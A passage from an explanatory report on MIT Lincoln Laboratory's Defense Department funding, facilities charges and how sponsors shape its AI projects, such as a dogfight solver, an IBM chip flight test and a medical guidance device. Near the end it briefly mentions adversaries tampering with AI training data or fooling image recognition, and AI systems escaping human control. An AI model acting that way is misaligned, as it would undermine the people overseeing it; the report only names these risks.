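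| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 4% | 4% |
| Advanced research portfolio | 3% | 3% |
| Air traffic control | 2% | 2% |

Missile defense, space and communications together receive 56 percent of the money. Air, missile and maritime defense is the largest area, at roughly $280 million a year if the shares apply to the obligations. The smaller changes in the table may mean little. The laboratory's own chart for 2025 has somewhat different shares from MIT's, with no area above 19 percent, so the two probably sort some projects differently. AI is not a mission area, and projects that use it are spread across the list, so the table does not show how much the laboratory spends on AI.

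### Work for agencies outside DoD

The laboratory lists only two major sponsors outside DoD, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA. It develops systems for the FAA that improve air traffic control and safety. It plans research on aircraft surveillance, collision avoidance and weather sensing as the government modernizes air traffic control.

The laboratory built a laser communications terminal for NASA that is about the size of a house cat. Engineers installed it on the Orion spacecraft in 2025 for Artemis II, a crewed mission around the Moon. Another NASA project, TROPICS, put miniature weather sensors on small satellites to observe tropical storms. Each sensor is a hundredth the size of a traditional one and costs 2 percent as much. The laboratory cannot sell the sensors commercially, so it licensed the design to Tomorrow.io, a company that has since launched its own satellites.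 The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also uses systems from the laboratory to monitor the weather.

These agencies have to use the Air Force's contract, which requires several steps beyond those for a defense project. If NASA wants another weather sensor, it must first request use of the contract by signing an interagency agreement with the Air Force contract office at Hanscom. MIT is not a party to this agreement, which must cite a law that permits the arrangement, such as the Economy Act. That act allows federal agencies to buy goods and services through one another. If NASA relies on it, one of NASA's contracting officers, or another official designated by the agency's head, must approve a written justification.

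NASA then pays for the research and adds a charge for the Air Force office's services. It must also accept the contract's existing terms.

In 2024 the Air Force office needed about 35 business days to put a complete unclassified project from a civilian agency on contract, compared with the 23 it now needs for a defense project. Each later installment took about 37 business days, compared with 20 for DoD. A civilian agency that pays in installments must therefore send each one more than seven weeks before the laboratory needs it. Civilian work is a small part of the total, probably less because of this delay than because DoD sponsors the laboratory for its own needs and most of the staff and equipment are there to meet them.

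### Money that the laboratory allocates itself

The laboratory has more freedom to choose its research with one small part of its budget. Congress appropriates this money, the Under Secretary's office administers it, and the laboratory's Technology Office distributes it among projects that staff propose. The Technology Office consults the Under Secretary's office about national security priorities, but staff do not need to find a program manager elsewhere in government to pay for their proposals.

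One current project came from a yearly staff contest, whose topic that year was mass casualties. The winning team proposed using enzymes to remove the molecules that make type A and type B blood dangerous for some recipients. The team is now trying to turn type B blood into type O, which far more patients can receive, and is building portable equipment to do this near a battlefield. The fund also supports research with universities.

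The laboratory does not state the size of the fund in its main public reports. The "advanced research portfolio" in the table may be this fund, because the name fits and the work does not belong to any one mission. If so, the fund is a little over $40 million a year.

Technology Office money may have much more influence than its amount suggests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimates that 30 percent of its sponsored programs each year can be traced to research that began with this money, which would be almost 270 of the 893 programs in fiscal 2025. In those cases, the laboratory started the research itself, rather than waiting for DoD to bring it a problem, and a sponsor later paid to continue it.

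The 30 percent is the laboratory's own figure, however, and it depends on how direct a program's link to the fund must be to count. A radar program might count because it uses one component the fund helped develop, even if the sponsor would have ordered the radar anyway. The figure is good evidence that the fund produces ideas sponsors want, but weaker evidence that the laboratory sets the sponsors' agenda.

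DoD's own laboratories have a similar fund, but raising money for it is more awkward. Their directors may set aside a percentage of the laboratory's budget for research they choose, and may charge a percentage fee to the offices that order work from them. GAO found in 2018 that some Army directors charged less than the rules allowed because they feared driving customers away. Lincoln avoids this problem because Congress pays for its fund separately.

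### The limit on staff time

Congress limits FFRDC staff-years, so even a sponsor with enough money may be unable to get work done at Lincoln. Sponsors must put a budget code on every funding document, partly so that officials can report the staff-years at the end of each year.

It is unclear how tightly this limit constrains Lincoln. Its number of defense projects grew between 2019 and 2021 but its share did not, as one would expect if the limit were holding back growth. But the laboratory had 2,133 professional technical staff in 2025, almost twice its share of 1,134 staff-years, and its work for civilian agencies is much too small to explain the difference. Unless Lincoln's share has risen sharply since 2021, the staff-year count must leave out much of the staff's time.

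The limit also applies to labor rather than dollars. A project that spends most of its budget on parts and test flights uses less of the allowance than an equally expensive project that is mostly analysis. The limit may therefore restrict how much defense work the laboratory's own engineers can do, but it sets no fixed cap on the laboratory's income.

### The facilities charge and new buildings

Sponsors also help pay to modernize the laboratory. Many of its buildings are more than 70 years old and do not meet current standards for research. DoD and the laboratory have agreed on a plan to replace or repair them in phases. Every project, including those for civilian agencies, contributes through a facilities modernization charge.

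The Joint Advisory Committee approves the total charge for the coming year. The laboratory divides it into 12 equal monthly amounts and splits each among the active projects in proportion to their allowable costs, which are the costs that the government agrees to reimburse:

project's monthly charge = (yearly charge ÷ 12) × (project's allowable costs ÷ allowable costs of all active projects)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the committee approves $60 million for the year, or $5 million a month. In October the projects have allowable costs of $100 million in total, of which a radar project accounts for $2 million, or 2 percent, so it pays $100,000. If the other projects cut back in November and the total falls to $80 million, the same $2 million of radar work makes up 2.5 percent, and the charge rises to $125,000. A sponsor can therefore pay more for buildings without doing more research,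 because others are doing less. The committee has some reason to keep the charge down, since several of its members run organizations that pay it.

The laboratory finished replacing its high-voltage electrical system in January 2026 and is planning two large buildings:

- **The Compound Semiconductor Laboratory–Microsystem Integration Facility** will have 160,000 square feet for making specialized chips, including sensors for surveillance and superconducting circuits for quantum computers. It is under construction and should open in 2028.
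- **The Engineering Prototyping Facility** will have 290,000 square feet for designing, building and testing prototypes. It is still in design. Construction should start in 2028, and the building should open in 2030.

The laboratory's published plans do not give the cost of either building or the source of the money. Military construction funds, which Lincoln has used for new buildings before, probably pay for most of the work. The facilities charge may cover equipment, moving costs and repairs to older buildings, though the laboratory does not explain how the costs are divided. If the prototyping building depends on military construction money, its schedule is less secure than the chip facility's, because construction is more than a year away and the armed services could divert the money before then. The 2026 review criticized the services for repeatedly diverting such money.

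## How the arrangement shapes the laboratory's AI work

Lincoln builds AI mainly to interpret sensor data and help people react to it, whether the data comes from a missile-defense radar, a security camera or an ultrasound probe. Its sponsors ask for this kind of AI, and the laboratory has worked on radar since it was founded. The arrangement with DoD also affects how AI projects start, whose products the laboratory tests, who finishes its inventions and how much outsiders can learn about them.

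### Sponsors choose the problems

Lincoln's funding breakdown has no separate line for AI, although the laboratory has an AI and machine learning category for its patents and other intellectual property. The difference makes sense because sponsors pay to solve a problem such as missile defense, and AI is one of several tools the engineers may use.

Missile-defense systems have to identify objects on radar quickly, and machine-learning software needs many examples to learn how. Lincoln's engineers had sensor data on hundreds of missile threats, including missiles that Iran and the Houthis fired in the Middle East. They used the data to build a physics-based model of how missiles appear on radar, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Missile Defense Agency and its contractors can now use it to generate large sets of artificial radar signatures to train and test their own AI.

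Civilian agencies sponsor similar work. For the Department of Homeland Security, the laboratory wrote software that searches surveillance video from large camera networks, and several public facilities now use it. For the FAA and the Defense Department, it is developing a collision-avoidance system that relies partly on machine learning. Its researchers predict that the helicopter version will cut the risk of a midair collision by more than 95 percent.

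The laboratory's account of its work in 2025 includes no attempt to build a general-purpose language model like those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its sponsors have no obvious reason to ask for such a model, since DoD can buy access to commercial ones. The laboratory's computers would also limit an attempt, although its AI supercomputer ranked as the most powerful at any US university that year.

### EDGES and the internal research fund

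The Technology Office uses its internal research fund to support projects such as the Edge-Compute Differential Game Solver (EDGES), which chooses maneuvers for an aircraft in a dogfight.

EDGES calculates each maneuver in an air fight from a mathematical model of the fight. Most recent research on autonomous air combat instead uses machine learning, in which a program flies a huge number of simulated fights and learns which maneuvers win. Machine learning takes a great deal of training data, and the resulting automated pilot may do things that its designers can't explain.

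The method comes from differential game theory, the study of contests in which the players' choices continuously change the situation. In the textbook version with two players, *x* stands for the state of the fight, such as the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft. One pilot chooses controls *u* and the opponent chooses controls *v*. The laws of motion determine how the state changes:

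dx/dt = f(x, u, v)

The solver looks for the *u* that gives the best result, assuming the opponent replies with the best possible *v*. A real opponent may do something else, so EDGES solves the problem again from the newly observed situation within a fraction of a second. Engineers can inspect the model and the goal behind each maneuver, which is harder with a trained neural network. But the maneuvers are only as good as the model of the two aircraft.

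In 2025, EDGES solved simulated maneuvers between two F-16 fighters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls this one of the most complex problems anyone has tackled with game theory, but gives no win rate and no comparison with a human pilot or a machine-learning program. The result shows that the calculation is feasible for realistic aircraft, but not whether EDGES fights well. The Air Force's X-62A test aircraft had already flown a dogfight under AI control in 2024. The laboratory also plans to apply EDGES to defense against drone swarms and to satellite maneuvers.

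The same fund supports research that is much further from use. Lincoln is developing computer chips made of superconducting circuits, which might run AI on up to 100 times less power than ordinary chips once they are cold enough. Its first core chip, made in 2025, has 15,000 superconducting switches in place of transistors, and Lincoln is still testing basic functions such as memory. A program manager with a two-year deadline would be unlikely to fund this work.

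Both projects still fit DoD's needs closely because staff know that a project will eventually need a sponsor. The fund gives staff more freedom to choose a project's method than its purpose.

### NorthPole and the testing of commercial products

Because Lincoln is not allowed to compete with industry, a company can let the laboratory's engineers examine a new product with less fear of helping a rival. The laboratory's test of NorthPole, an AI chip from IBM, is an example.

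An ordinary computer spends much of its time and energy moving data between the processor and separate memory, while NorthPole keeps all its memory on the chip. In IBM's tests on a standard image-recognition program, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as common graphics chips of the same manufacturing generation, according to DefenseScoop's *What IBM’s new AI-enabling, brain-inspired computer chips could mean for DOD* (2023). That would be useful on a drone, which has little power to spare and may lose contact with distant data centers.

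Lincoln's engineers installed IBM's NorthPole chip on their Airborne Radar Testbed, a Saab 340B aircraft with several kinds of sensors, and flew it over Joint Base Cape Cod. The chip accurately detected test vehicles on the ground as fast as the sensor data arrived, and it used "significantly less power than other commercial AI processors", according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing*. The laboratory did not say how many vehicles the chip missed, how much power it used or which processors it was compared with, all of which a buyer would need to know. The account does establish that the chip works on a moving aircraft with real sensors, which IBM's laboratory tests could not show.

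Lincoln earns nothing if IBM's NorthPole chip succeeds, but DoD, its main customer, had a stake in the result. The project had lost its government funding by 2021, when Maynard Holliday, a Pentagon technology official, learned of it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then paid to finish the chip and make it in small numbers. DefenseScoop quoted Holliday calling it "game-changing" while government laboratories were still looking for uses for it.

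The ban on competition also can't be essential for this kind of work, because the Air Force Research Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories were developing uses for NorthPole in 2023 too. Lincoln added an aircraft with the right sensors and people who knew how to use it for flight tests.

### AI-GUIDE and the handover to industry

The laboratory normally stops at the prototype, so someone else has to turn its inventions into products. In 2025 it made 55 transfers at the government's direction, to military programs or to companies. Sixty percent went to industry for more development or production, and 30 percent reached operational use.

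One AI project now going through a handover is AI-GUIDE, a handheld device that helps a medic put a needle into a major blood vessel. Soldiers with internal bleeding in the torso may need blood and fluids quickly, and reaching a large vein or artery normally takes a clinician who can read ultrasound images. The device works as follows:

1. The medic holds an ultrasound probe against the patient's body.
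2. AI software identifies the blood vessel in the image, and a screen tells the medic how to position the device.
3. A robotic mechanism inserts the needle.
4. The medic passes a guidewire through the needle, and then a catheter along the wire.

The Army's Combat Casualty Care Research Program proposed the idea and paid for the work, which Lincoln did with Massachusetts General Hospital. *AI-Enabled, Ultrasound-Guided Handheld Robotic Device for Femoral Vascular Access* (Brattain, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for the large blood vessels at the top of the leg. Seven of the paper's twelve authors worked at Lincoln and five at the hospital.

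In early tests of the device, eleven users, from novices to experts, hit the target every time on phantoms, which are artificial models of the body. The novices took less than a minute. In pigs, the success rate was 95 percent, according to the research poster *AI-GUIDE*. One experienced operator did all the pig procedures and could see only the device's simple display, not the ultrasound image. That made the test a fair check of the guidance, but it did not show how a tired medic with little training would do on a bleeding patient. The poster puts the device at level 5 on DoD's nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning developers have validated it in a relevant environment but not yet demonstrated a full prototype in use.

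Staff from Lincoln and the hospital founded a company, AutonomUS Medical Technologies, to bring AI-GUIDE to market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has named it a breakthrough device, a status announced in April 2025, according to Air Force Medicine's *Combat casualty care technology receives FDA breakthrough designation for the 'AI-GUIDE'* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but is not approval to sell the device. MIT Lincoln Laboratory said in 2026 that the transfer was still under way.

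The handover gives the device a route to civilian hospitals that an Army research program could not easily provide. It also complicates Lincoln's claim to have no commercial interest in its advice. The original development team ran the phantom and pig tests, and a former Lincoln engineer from that team is now the company's vice president of engineering. Such overlap is common in medical technology, and regulators will want further evidence. But staff members who may start a company have a commercial interest even though MIT receives no fee.

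### The AI Accelerator and MIT's campus

In 2019 the Department of the Air Force (DAF) signed a cooperative agreement with MIT to set up the DAF–MIT AI Accelerator, a joint program of basic AI research. The Air Force planned to spend $15 million a year on at least ten projects, according to Campus Technology's *MIT, Air Force Launch AI Accelerator* (2019). That is about 1 percent of Lincoln's current yearly revenue, and Lincoln shares the money with the campus.

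In the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, MIT professors and students work on projects with Lincoln's researchers, while Air Force and Space Force personnel join the teams and explain what the services need. The roboticist Daniela Rus directs the program for MIT, and Colonel Mark Weems directs it for the Air Force. The first ten projects ran for three years. The number has since grown to more than 20, and the Air Force and MIT renewed the agreement in 2024 for another five years, according to the program.

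One team studied ways to detect attacks on computer networks. Nvidia has adopted some of its techniques, US Cyber Command has added them to its training environment, and the Air Force has used them to uncover large-scale spoofing, in which attackers disguise the source of their traffic. Another team is writing software for groups of autonomous vehicles that would search for people in war or disaster zones. The program also trains military staff. In August 2025, it gave the Air Force Test Pilot School a two-week course on AI (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025, *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*).

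The accelerator depends less on Lincoln's legal status than the other cases do. The Air Force made the agreement with MIT as a university, and could have made a similar one with a university that had no FFRDC. Lincoln's share probably still goes through the prime contract, because the sponsoring agreement requires this for all of the laboratory's federal work. Few universities have, as MIT does, both laboratory engineers who can work on secret military problems and campus professors and students who do open research.

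A dispute between DoD and leading universities could make this partnership harder. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth canceled officers' fellowships at institutions including MIT and Carnegie Mellon, Fortune (2026) reported. MIT lost seven fellowships for senior officers, according to its student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Lincoln's own fellowship program had 23 officers in 2025, some of whom also study on campus. The cancellations may reduce their number. The accelerator operates under a separate agreement and invited papers for a workshop scheduled for June 2026.

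### What outsiders can read

Sponsors decide how widely the laboratory may share its results. For each project, the sponsor chooses a distribution statement, a label that specifies who may receive the documents. Statement A allows public release, while others limit documents to groups such as government agencies and their contractors. The sponsor must also identify any controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government restricts by law or policy. The laboratory asks sponsors to do this in writing at the start, partly so it can find suppliers with the required computer security.

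These labels can keep even unclassified AI research from the public. They may explain why the laboratory gives no error rates for NorthPole or win rates for EDGES, although a report for general readers might leave out such figures anyway. DoD also sometimes takes over the results of internally funded research at a classified level. Public documents are therefore a poor guide to how much of Lincoln's AI work concerns weapons, since sponsors are more likely to release information about a medical device than about a targeting system.

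The laboratory released 22 open-source software projects in fiscal 2025. One of them, the Igloo Rehosting Platform, lets security researchers look for flaws in the software of a router or camera by running it without the device. Anyone can check and reuse such code, so it is better evidence than a description in a report. But sponsors also influence what is released. The government office that paid for Igloo asked the laboratory to make it public. Outsiders get the tools that sponsors are willing to share, which may not be the ones that most need outside scrutiny.

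### AI security and the wider risks

Lincoln's work on AI security concerns the systems that DoD uses. An enemy might alter an object so that image-recognition software misidentifies it, or tamper with the data a system learns from. The laboratory says it plans to work with DoD and the intelligence agencies on ways to assess and improve the security and reliability of AI in the most critical missions. It treats this work as part of cybersecurity, one of its mission areas.

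Some related research comes from the laboratory's partners. Army Colonel Ian Fleischmann, a military fellow, studied how the Army should change its organization and policies to protect AI from attack. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator lists a project on "Truthful and Secure Multimodal Agents", which are AI systems that act on text, images and other data. It lists another on explainable AI and "transparent value alignment". Both subjects overlap with civilian research on AI safety. The Accelerator aims to improve Air Force operations and meet broader social needs, so these projects could be useful outside the military.

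Neither the laboratory's public mission statement nor its published plans mention the wider risks of advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps an amateur make a biological weapon. The plans do include AI that gives early warning of disease outbreaks, which would help against a biological attack from any source. The arrangement does not clearly prevent research on these wider risks, and Lincoln's security clearances and test facilities would help it examine dangerous systems. The laboratory would need a sponsor to pay for the work, or the Technology Office to start it.

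### The Under Secretary's larger AI role

Lincoln's primary sponsor now also runs much of DoD's effort to adopt commercial AI. Hegseth has put Under Secretary Emil Michael in charge of two more organizations: the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which puts AI to use across the department, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology. Michael told a House subcommittee in May that the change would replace a fragmented system with a unified one (*Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, 2026).

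Michael has also cut the department's list of critical technologies from fourteen to six, including applied AI. One official is responsible for each and must produce results within months. The best-known result so far is GenAI.mil, which gives DoD staff access to language models from American companies. It gained more than 1.4 million users in five months. DoD has also made agreements with eight companies to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks.

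In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy covering AI for combat, intelligence and the department's internal business. Michael's summary for Congress describes a department moving past theoretical research and small trials, but it includes no particular task for research centers such as Lincoln. Elsewhere in the statement, he said his office's job was not "to produce white papers".

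Michael's office may favor Lincoln projects that produce something usable within months, which would suit the drone interceptor better than superconducting chips. It may also want Lincoln to test more commercial AI, because the department buys so many models and needs an evaluator that isn't selling a competing one.

But a test of GenAI.mil would put the laboratory in an awkward position. Michael presented the system to Congress as a major success, and his office approves Lincoln's program and assesses its performance. If Lincoln's engineers reported a serious security flaw, they would be criticizing a project of the official responsible for their laboratory. They might well be frank anyway, since they value their professional reputation and a hidden flaw could do far more damage later. Before the change, the office that bought the AI was separate from the one that supervised the laboratory.

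### Comparison with two other centers

Lincoln's AI work does not seem to depend mainly on its FFRDC status, since the Applied Physics Laboratory does similar work without that status and the Software Engineering Institute, another FFRDC, does different work.

The Software Engineering Institute is an FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for DoD. It specializes in software and cybersecurity, and in 2023 it set up a team to respond to security flaws in AI systems, much as its older emergency team does for ordinary software. It has the same legal status as Lincoln but no comparable history of building radars and satellite sensors, so its purpose and expertise explain its AI work better than its legal status does.

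The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins is a UARC, yet it has worked on the same problem as EDGES. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency hired it to build a simulated arena where AI programs could fight each other in aerial combat. Companies and universities entered their programs, and in the 2020 final the winning program beat an Air Force pilot in all five simulated fights. The Applied Physics Laboratory acted as a neutral host for other organizations' technology, much as Lincoln did with NorthPole. Evidently a UARC can play this role too, at least when the sponsor and the competitors trust it.

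The comparison suggests that sponsors' needs and a center's existing skills largely determine the subjects of its AI research. FFRDC status has more effect on the terms of the work, including the contract awarded without competition and the restrictions on manufacturing. Two other centers are too few for a firm conclusion, and all three depend on DoD, so the comparison can't show what a center with mainly civilian sponsors would do.
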